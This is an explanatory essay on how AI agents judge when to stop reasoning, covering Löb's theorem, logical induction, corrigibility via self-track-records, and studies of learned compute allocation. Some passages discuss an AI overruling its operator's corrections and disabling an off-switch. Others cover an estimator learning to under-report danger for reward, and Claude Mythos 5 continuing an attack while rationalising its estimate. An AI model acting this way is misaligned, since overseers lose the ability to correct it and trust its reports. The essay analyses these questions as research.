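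Jhawar and Wang also prove that the evidence is sufficient exactly when the same act is best in every situation that could have produced it. The agent doesn't need to know which of these situations it is in.

Experiments with image classifiers show how easily a summary of the evidence can leave out what matters. The classifiers received the same pictures in a random or a correlated order, and the experiments compared five choices, including no adjustment. The best choice differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on one benchmark and in 33 of 36 on another. In the 82 pairs from the first benchmark where the change mattered most, selectors that used only overall statistics never changed their choice, because reordering leaves those statistics the same. A selector that also tracked changes over time switched in 92.7% of those pairs.

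This extra information did not always help. When Jhawar and Wang varied the conditions at random instead, the selector that tracked order did slightly worse than one that used overall statistics. New evidence helps only if it distinguishes situations that call for different actions. For example, radar might help the robot see a dark car, but a second camera of the same kind would not.

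## Whether an agent can vouch for its own reasoning

An agent can have all the evidence it needs and still not know what follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the example of a box with one input chute and two output chutes. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated chain of moving parts that sends a ball to one of the outputs. An agent that doesn't know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty. But an agent with the full blueprint may still be unable to predict where the ball will come out, because tracing its path takes too long. This is logical uncertainty, like Savage's doubt about a remote digit of π, and the agent can reduce it just by thinking.

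### Confidence in an unfinished calculation

Ordinary probability theory doesn't tell an agent how far to trust a calculation it has only half finished. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument gives it a probability of zero. The sensible estimate for someone who hasn't done the calculation is 10%, which breaks the laws of probability in both cases.

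The agent could apply the law only to implications it has already proved. That would allow an estimate of 10%, but also 0.1% or 99%.

An agent might hope to get around all this by proving, once and for all, that its way of reasoning is reliable.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Proofs are strings of symbols that can be coded as numbers, so the agent can also prove things about its own proofs. It would be useful for the agent to have a general rule that whatever it proves is true. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that the agent can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can already prove $P$, so it cannot establish the rule for claims it has no other way to prove.

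To see why, let $P$ be the claim that a certain bridge is safe. The proof uses a sentence $S$ that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, then the bridge is safe." Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic.

1. Suppose there were a proof of $S$. The agent could check that proof, and so could also prove that $S$ is provable. Combining this with what $S$ states, it could prove that the bridge is safe.
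2. The agent can follow step 1 itself. It therefore proves that if $S$ is provable, then "the bridge is safe" is provable.
3. Now the agent applies its rule: if "the bridge is safe" is provable, then the bridge is safe. With step 2, this gives "if $S$ is provable, then the bridge is safe".
4. That is exactly what $S$ states, so the agent has proved $S$.
5. The agent can check that it has proved $S$, so by step 3 it concludes that the bridge is safe.

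The agent reached this conclusion without knowing anything about the bridge. It could use the same steps to prove that the bridge is unsafe, or that 0 = 1. An agent that adopts the rule for every claim is therefore inconsistent and can prove anything.

A much weaker rule, "I will never prove that 0 = 1", has the same effect. It is the general rule applied to one false claim, and Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

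Limiting the agent to short proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to searches that stop at a fixed proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives this version and uses it to show that two copies of a program will cooperate even if each does so only when it can find a proof that the other will. The length limit must be high enough for both searches to succeed. Finding the proof makes the claim true because the program acts on it, but proving that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge any safer.

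### Approving a successor

The theorem matters most when an agent considers replacing itself or changing how it reasons. Suppose the robot at the kerb wants to install a faster planner, which will cross a road only after proving that the road is safe. The robot can't work out in advance what the planner will do on every road; if it could, it wouldn't need the planner. It has to approve the planner's general method, which means proving that whenever the planner proves a road safe, the road is safe. If the planner uses the robot's own axioms, then by Löb's theorem, a robot that could prove this could also prove that every road is safe, including one with a truck on it.

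Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would like to argue that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's own reasoning is sound. Researchers call the barrier to this argument the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains that a tiling agent is one that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

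One way around the obstacle is for the robot to approve a planner with weaker axioms. The usual axioms of set theory, for example, prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the planner could then approve only an even weaker successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. The robot could also ask the planner for its proof on each road and check it line by line. This is sound, since once the robot has checked a proof, it has proved the result itself, but the robot must stay involved in every decision.

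Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical agents will have to reason with probabilities rather than insist on proof, but they report that many of the obstacles proof-based agents face also arose in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Two years later, logical induction overcame several of them.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays \$1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a claim a probability of 30% one day, anyone can buy or sell its share that day for 30 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes one result after another. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains grow without limit. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit its prices using a strategy that a computer can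 work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time).

Suppose the agent keeps pricing claims of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares gains an average of 5 cents on each and can keep doing so forever. A logical inductor's prices for these claims must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

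Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can do this. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one fund. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the fund's total gains never exceed one dollar.

Such an agent comes to trust its own later reasoning. Roughly, for any claim $\phi$ and probability $p$,

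$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \,\big|\, P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". Suppose the agent now thinks a claim is unlikely. If someone asks how likely the claim would be, given that the agent will later put it above 95%, the agent will answer at least 95%. It also expects its later estimate to equal its present one on average, which is the coherence that the formula for the value of a computation requires.

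Self-reference no longer produces a contradiction, because the agent can trust a sentence to a degree, which an agent that deals only in proofs cannot do. One example is the sentence "On day $n$, the agent will give this sentence a probability below 80%." If the agent gives it 90%, the sentence is false and the probability was too high, while 50% would make it true and be too low. A logical inductor's probability settles so close to 80% that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

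If its axioms are consistent, the agent also learns to trust them. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the agent becomes nearly certain that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction. It never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of every length. This trust is weaker than the proof of consistency that Löb's theorem rules out, but it seems to be enough for an agent that will only ever read finite proofs.

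### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

But all of these results concern what happens eventually. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate the agent makes today is reliable.

No one can supply a general waiting time either. Suppose a program could calculate, for each claim, a day after which the agent's probability would be above 99% if the claim were provable, and likewise for every higher threshold. Someone could then run a theorem prover alongside the agent. If the claim is provable, the prover eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the agent's probability settles somewhere below 100%, so it eventually misses one of the deadlines. This would reveal whether each claim is provable, which no program can do for every claim.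 Garrabrant and colleagues therefore conclude that no program can calculate all these deadlines. Useful deadlines may still exist for narrow classes of claims.

A logical inductor also can't concentrate its computation on the one calculation that a decision depends on, and its running time is enormous. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), one of the main gaps in the theory is that it lacks any effective estimate of how much computation a task will need. An agent that must act by a deadline needs such an estimate.

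### Learning which advice to follow

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices instead of beliefs. In one example, a variant of Savage's bet, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or an option that pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. A sensible agent that can't calculate the digit takes the 0.6.

In another example, an agent chooses between two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew everything would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take the second instead. If it knew it would take the second, that option would be worth nothing, so it would take the first. So no agent that always takes the best option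 can know everything about its own choices.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask only that the agent learn over a long series of decisions. Each time, it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- On average, in the long run, its estimates are no higher than the rewards it gets.
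- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if its rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its promises.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 0.6 and a reward that depends on a new digit of π and averages 0.5. A hypothesis that always chooses the digit and bids 0.9 loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid. One that chooses the 0.6 and bids 0.6 always breaks even, so the agent ends up taking the 0.6.

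The theory implies that if the agent can easily identify a fallback action that always gives at least a certain reward, its average reward will eventually be at least that high.

But the agent has to learn by trying things. Rescale the robot's utilities so that a safe crossing is worth 1, waiting 0.994 and a collision 0, and suppose that 5% of roads are dangerous and the robot can't tell which. It should always wait. Under one hypothesis, though, it should cross every time and will get 1. No policy averages 1 on these roads, so if the robot doesn't overestimate, its estimates will keep falling below that figure. It must therefore keep testing the hypothesis, and only a collision counts as evidence against it. The robot can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if it keeps having collisions forever, though they can become increasingly rare, so the criterion suits an agent that can survive its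 mistakes.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the other limit. They hold that there can be no theory of how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem approximately. Their own theory makes a general agent much easier to design than Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality does, but the agent behaves well only in the long run.

They also prove that the agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. If it considers every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit, it can't run within that limit. An agent approving a smarter successor is in the opposite position, because it has less computing power than the successor it judges. According to the research profile *Abram Demski*, Demski now studies this kind of case with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific progress and the other AI, and asks when the first should trust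 the second.

Small errors in an agent's trust in its own reasoning may at least lead to only small errors in its decisions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that must predict which act its later self will rate best, and finds that an error in this prediction causes no larger an error in the agent's decision about modifying itself. The prediction error still has to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

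### Deferring because similar reasoning has failed before

An agent that can't prove its reasoning sound may still know how often it has been wrong. Forecasters call using such a record taking the outside view. If someone feels sure a project will take a week, but their last five "one-week" projects each took a month, they should plan for a month. The AI researcher Alex Turner has suggested that this habit is a large part of *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares and Fallenstein had asked what kind of reasoning could reflect the fact that an agent is incomplete and may be dangerously flawed. Turner answers that the agent should study its own algorithm's flaws and allow for them.

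In his example, a software assistant is about to wipe its boss's computer because it is very sure the boss wants this. Before acting, it simulates its own algorithm working for many imaginary bosses, whose wishes it knows because it invented them. Suppose it simulates 1,000 bosses, and in 50 cases the algorithm becomes 99% sure that the boss wants a wipe, but is right in only 5 of them. The assistant should then treat its 99% certainty as a 10% chance and leave the computer alone. An agent about to disable its own off-switch could run the same check. To avoid a regress like the one over whether more deliberation is worthwhile, the simulated assistants either don't run the check or run it only to a fixed depth.

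One objection is that an agent able to model its errors could correct for them. Once the assistant has replaced 99% with 10%, it can choose the act with the highest expected utility, and deference plays no further role. Worse, an agent that thinks it has already learned everything its operators could teach it has no reason to accept their corrections.

Turner accepts that an ideal reasoner could just carry out the best policy, but thinks explicit checks on one's own record are still worthwhile for everyone else. This reply is strongest when an agent knows how often it errs but not what the right answer is. If an algorithm is wrong 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the agent should reverse its answers. But if an assistant is choosing among ten things its boss might want, learning that its favourite is wrong 90% of the time doesn't tell it which of the other nine is right. The assistant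 has corrected its confidence but still doesn't know what to do. Because the boss does know, asking is better, by the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks as in the kerb example.

On this argument, whether the assistant should defer depends on how often it is right in simulated disagreements with its boss. If it is right 99% of the time, it should overrule the boss. Turner regards that as a merit, since the agent should override a correction only when it really does know better. An operator who wants an off-switch that works in every case will need some other reason for the agent to respect it.

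The record may also be wrong, because the assistant builds its imaginary bosses from its own model of people. If that model includes the false assumption that nobody cares about files they haven't opened for a year, every imaginary boss will be happy to lose them, and the check will confirm the mistake. This is the missing-hypothesis problem again, and Turner concedes it makes him pessimistic about simple versions of the idea. A record of real cases avoids this circularity, but only if somebody noticed the errors and the agent was still running afterwards.

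An agent that checks its reasoning against its record on similar cases must also decide which cases count as similar. It might have been right 10% of the time about wiping computers and 95% of the time about freeing disk space, and wiping a computer also frees disk space. An agent that wants to go ahead can pick the second figure, much as Claude Mythos 5 lowered its estimate that a target was real when someone asked why it was continuing. The check is more trustworthy if the operator chooses the comparison cases before the agent has a plan to defend.

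## Whether the judgment must be built in or can be learned

An operator who chooses an agent's comparison cases in advance has built part of its judgment into the design. A designer could build in much more, or leave nearly everything to training. The best choice may differ from one part of the judgment to another. For the robot at the kerb, there are four parts:

- an estimate of how reliable its conclusion is, such as a 0.4% chance of danger
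- a threshold for that estimate, here 0.59%
- a weight for the harm if the act goes badly, here a loss of 1,004 compared with waiting
- a fallback action, here waiting

The robot should cross if the chance of danger is below $G/(G+H)$, so setting the gain $G$ and the harm $H$ also sets the threshold. Conversely, a learned threshold implies a weight on harm. A robot that learns by trial and error to cross whenever the chance of danger is below 5% is acting as if a collision were only 19 times as bad as a safe crossing is good, which makes the harm 114 instead of 1,004. No one chose that figure, and people will notice it only if they work it out from the robot's behaviour.

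### The case for building it in

Soares and Fallenstein argue that it is hard to justify confidence in a rule of thumb without an account of the problem it solves. Their example is chess. No program can search the full tree of possible moves, but the tree defines perfect play, so programmers can explain why a shorter search should find good moves. Without that idea, even a careful thinker could go badly wrong, as Edgar Allan Poe did in 1836 when he argued that no machine could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

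They don't think testing can replace such an account, because a program may pass its tests for reasons nobody has considered. In a 2002 experiment, a genetic algorithm had to produce a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, so the circuit would presumably have failed in a room without them.

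Soares and Fallenstein, writing about machines smarter than people, accept that working technology has often come before the theory, but they hold that theory must come first where mistakes can kill people. Part of the theory of when to stop thinking already exists. The value-of-computation formula, like the game tree, usually can't be calculated exactly, but it defines what a stopping rule should approximate. Designers still have to show that a particular rule approximates it well enough where the agent will use it.

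Training also provides little feedback about rare disasters. Suppose a program acts 500 times during training. Without a safety check, each act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 1 per act. The check prevents these losses and reduces the payoff of each act by 0.5, so the program should always run it. But 500 unchecked acts have a 61% chance of causing no disaster. In that case, skipping the check brings a higher payoff every time, and training will teach the program to skip it.

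A designer who knows about the danger can require the check, or can train the program in simulations where the disaster happens much more often than it does in reality. Both remedies work only if somebody has thought of the disaster, though a program trained this way may also learn to avoid similar disasters that nobody simulated.

### The case for learning it

To build the judgment in, the designer has to know what to build. Exact metareasoning is intractable for the designer's computer as well as the agent's, and the simple rules designers can write down have known faults. For example, the one-step rule tends to stop too early.

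The best cues also depend on the environment. Callaway and colleagues studied an agent that could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. Because this problem can be solved exactly, they could test how well two simpler quantities, the gain from one more computation and the gain from perfect information, predict the true value of further computation. When each computation reduced the payoff by 0.001, the best formula gave perfect information a weight of 0.76 and the single computation a weight of 0.46. When each computation reduced the payoff by 0.1, perfect information had a weight of 0 and the single computation a weight of 1. A designer who fixed either pair of weights would have built an agent that misjudged the value of further computation in the other case.

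### Learning which computations to run

In 2018, Callaway and colleagues proposed a way to learn these weights, called Bayesian metalevel policy search. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of continuing to compute must lie between the gain from one computation, $G_1$, and the gain from perfect information, $G_{\text{all}}$. The method estimates the value of computation $c$ as

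$$\hat V(c) = w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_{\text{all}} + w_3 G_{\text{part}} - w_4\,\text{cost}(c)$$

where $G_{\text{part}}$ is the gain from perfect information about only those facts that $c$ concerns. The first three weights add up to 1. The last is at least 1, because the agent may go on to run further computations and will have to pay for those as well. A search program tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps the ones that give the best average result.

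The learned policy achieved 99.1% of the best possible score on the earlier problem of choosing among two to five actions, and 98.4% on small planning problems. A general-purpose neural network trained from scratch on the first task, with more than five times as many examples, scored 0.58, compared with 0.65 for the learned weights. Much of the success therefore came from what the designers built in, because they supplied the quantities to calculate and training had to find only three independent numbers.

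They also built in the harm. In their tornado example, evacuating a city has a value of −1, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit has a value of −20. The manager should therefore evacuate if the chance of serious damage is above 5%. Each city starts with a 10% chance. One simulation without serious damage lowers this to 5%, which is exactly the threshold, so a single simulation can't improve the decision. Two such simulations lower it to 3.3%, which is low enough for the residents to stay.

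The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly when given 24 hours of computer time and 10 or 30 cities. It took one to three milliseconds to choose a simulation, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. But the method assumes the agent has an exact model of how each computation will change its beliefs. A weather office can perhaps approximate such a model from past simulations, though writing one for a language model's chain of reasoning is much harder.

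### Charging an agent for its computation

Training can instead put a price on computation and let the agent find its own cues. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied this to language models. If $x$ is a question, $y$ the right answer and $z$ a chain of reasoning with $l(z)$ tokens, the reward is

$$R = \ln P(y \mid x, z) - \ln P(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

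The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the right answer, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for length. In each of five rounds, the model writes four chains for each question, and the training program discards those with below-average rewards and trains the model on the rest.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared this with STaR, an earlier method that keeps every chain that leads to the right answer, however long it is:

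| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The accuracy gains are within the margin of error, but the savings of 23% and 32% are clear. The models saved more on questions they could already answer without reasoning, so they had not just learned to write less on every question. The models are small by current standards, and their reasoning chains were short.

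The reward is an imperfect measure of value. Before the length penalty, reasoning that raises the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 1% receives a reward of 2.3, while reasoning that raises it from 50% to 100% receives only 0.7, even though the second improvement is far more useful to anyone who will act on the answer. The reward also has no term for harm, so it does not encourage longer reasoning about a drug dose than about a quiz question.

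*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) tested a similar penalty on agents that play Atari video games. A standard agent chooses a move 12 times a second. The paper's agent could hold each move for one, two, four or eight times as long, and it lost a little reward every time it made a new decision. With the same number of decisions in training, it outscored the standard agent on 75% of the 46 games. It made 3.6 decisions a second on average, 3.4 times fewer than the standard agent.

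In Pong, the agent usually made decisions more often as the ball approached its paddle and less often after it hit the ball. In Breakout, it made more decisions when the ball sped up and fewer when the ball was stuck behind the wall of bricks. A designer could have written such rules for Pong but would have needed different ones for each game.

Early in training on Breakout, though, the agent halved its decision rate within the first million decisions. It didn't yet know any good moves, so it gained nothing by thinking and avoided the penalty for it. Its decision rate rose again as it improved. This is harmless in a game, but an agent that learns on the job could do real damage if it learns that thinking is penalized before it learns that thinking can improve its actions.

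### Learning to report confidence

A model can also learn to reason more briefly without being penalized for length. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (September 2026), Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues interrupted models at intermediate points in their reasoning and measured their confidence in a provisional answer. They then trained each model to predict that confidence from its unfinished reasoning. They used only 600 problems, and the training neither rewarded shorter reasoning nor taught the model when to stop.

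Afterwards, the four models reasoned as usual, without reporting any confidence, but each wrote 10% to 19% less on average, with no significant change in accuracy. The largest reduction on any one benchmark was about 25%. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence labels so that they no longer matched the reasoning, one of the two models tested wrote almost as much as before, and the other wrote 4% more. The reduction therefore depended on the content of the labels.

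The training labels came from the model's own confidence, not from whether its answers were correct. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, one model wrote only 3% less and the other wrote 6% more. Hosseini and colleagues point out that their confidence score is not a calibrated probability. If a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, this method teaches it to predict that confidence. The training also produces no explicit threshold that an operator could adjust to get more caution on dangerous questions.

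### A separate process for control

A designer can impose the procedure for judging and leave the judgments to the model. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, a study from Meta published in September, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had one process, the controller, direct the other processes, or workers, that carried out the task. The controller had no training for this job. In four stages, it assesses the results so far, proposes what to do next, weighs the proposals against the remaining budget, and either sends instructions to the workers or stops. In a long proof, for example, it might find that one step is unverified and assign a worker to check it.

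Dahal and colleagues compared this with direct control, in which the same model chooses each action in a single step after reading the whole history. With the largest budgets, the separate controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 9.2 percentage points, and some are too small to rule out chance. With smaller budgets it sometimes lost, because its own deliberation used up part of the allowance. These are the scores on a test of rebuilding computer programs:

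| Model and control | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | about 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, separate | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, separate | 56.6% | 67.2% |

Part of the gain probably came from making more calls. With GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of the 1,200 calls, while the separate controller used most of them. The judgments also improved in some cases. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, the workers' confidence hardly distinguished right proofs from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, but the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. The gap was smaller for the other two models. On chess problems the separate controller did worse than direct control, apparently because further checking cast doubt on answers that were already right.

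The experiment can't show which part of the design matters, because Dahal and colleagues tested all of the separate controller's features together: distinct stages, a short summary instead of the full history, and its own access to stored results.

Simpler imposed rules have mixed effects. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six problems and one shared budget, a fifth of what they would normally use. One rule made the agent try every problem once before taking a second step that used the budget on any of them. Another added a limit on repeated checks. At least one rule raised the average score in six of nine combinations of model and subject. On programming problems, both rules helped all three models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.6 problems solved to 4.1 under the first rule. On abstract puzzles, the same rule cut Hy-3's score from 1.2 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest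 that an agent can run its first attempt at a program and get useful feedback, while a brief attempt at a puzzle uses up the budget without showing whether more work would help.

### Whether models respond to stakes

Good judgment about when to stop should depend on what is at stake. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving seven reasoning models 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions at once, as an exam with a single token budget. Each question was worth between 1 and 15 points. The models could see the point values and answer in any order.

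The models mostly worked from the top of the page. The table gives the correlation between the tokens a model used on a question and two features of that question. A value of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none:

| Questions in the exam | Point value | Position in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.48 |

A model should skip a valuable question it can't solve, so a weak correlation with points isn't a mistake by itself. Fan and colleagues therefore had each model answer every question separately with a large budget, and ranked the questions by points earned per token. In the ten-question exams, the questions that models chose to work on matched this ranking no better than chance. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve even with the large budget.

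When told to plan their budget, the models spread their effort over more questions but didn't direct it to the valuable ones. Among the five smaller models, the share of questions that got serious work in the longest exams rose from 40% to 54%, while the correlation between serious work and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. When the hardest questions were worth the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower with those questions first than with the order reversed.

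More capable models also favour early questions. Wang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and without tools every one was less accurate on the last problem than on the first. But the researchers made all the problems worth the same, so they didn't test whether these models respond to stakes.

Gaining points is also different from causing harm, so a model that ignores the marks on an exam might still take more care with a patient's medicine. Claude Mythos 5's behavior gives some reason to doubt this, since it continued an attack after estimating a 5% chance that its target was real, but that was one model in an unusual situation.

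The Atari agents did respond to stakes, making fewer decisions when Orenstein and colleagues raised the penalty for each one and more when they lowered it. The penalty was part of the agents' reward in training, whereas the exam models had only read about the points in their instructions. Training on many tasks with different stakes might therefore teach a model to respond to them. It would work best for stakes that are common in training, so rare disasters would remain a problem.

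### Learning the estimate and fixing the rest

A hybrid design lets the agent learn the estimate while people set the other parts. The tornado planner, an early case, learned which simulations to run but took the harm of a missed evacuation as given. KnowNo also works this way, applying a fixed rule to a language model's probabilities.

*DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned estimate and a fixed threshold to decide when a robot's planner should stop refining a prediction. The planner generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, keeps the best few, and generates new sequences similar to those. At each step of a sequence, it can refine its prediction up to three times. A small learned component estimates the chance that another refinement would noticeably improve the prediction, and the planner stops refining when that chance falls to the threshold.

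They also proved a condition under which a refinement can't change the planner's next step. Suppose the planner keeps the best two of five sequences, whose estimated costs are 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The gap between the worst sequence kept and the best one dropped is 3. If a refinement changes every estimate by less than 1.5, the same two sequences remain the best, and the planner's next step is the same. This is the $2e$ rule applied to a group of options. But the size of the changes is unknown until the refinement has been run, so in practice the program relies on the learned component.

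On four of five simulated tasks, this design did better than any fixed number of refinements, and on the fifth it equalled the best one. It needed few refinements, averaging between 1.00 and 1.26 predictions per step out of a possible four. But the gains were small. On the task with the largest improvement, the robot succeeded in 116 of 150 attempts instead of 111. Jin and colleagues also tried several thresholds and reported the one that worked best on each task, so their results don't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would do.

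The main advantage of a hybrid is that people can inspect and change the parts that carry the most risk. If an operator decides that a collision is twice as bad as they had thought, they can lower the robot's threshold without retraining the robot. They can also test the fallback separately. The learned part is also the easiest to get training data for, because every completed task shows whether an estimate was too high or too low.

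A fixed threshold is reliable only if the estimate it is applied to is accurate, and training can distort that estimate. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each delivery, and a separate program blocks any crossing with an estimated danger above 0.59%. Lower estimates allow more deliveries, which earn more reward. If the reward also trains the estimator, the robot may learn to report 0.5% for every road. The designer can avoid this by training the estimator separately and scoring it only on accuracy. The estimator still needs testing on dangerous roads, because it can be well calibrated overall and still fail to recognise them.

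Fixing the other parts has drawbacks too. The designer's list of harms will be incomplete, and a fallback such as stopping can be dangerous in a place the designer never considered, like a railway crossing. A language model trained on text about railway crossings may identify the danger when a fixed rule doesn't. One compromise is to let learning lower the danger threshold but never raise it above the designer's setting. A robot might learn that its camera is unreliable in fog and require a danger below 0.3% there, but nothing it learned could raise the threshold above 0.59%. It would wait at some roads that were safe to cross, and a person would still have to tell it not to wait on a railway crossing.
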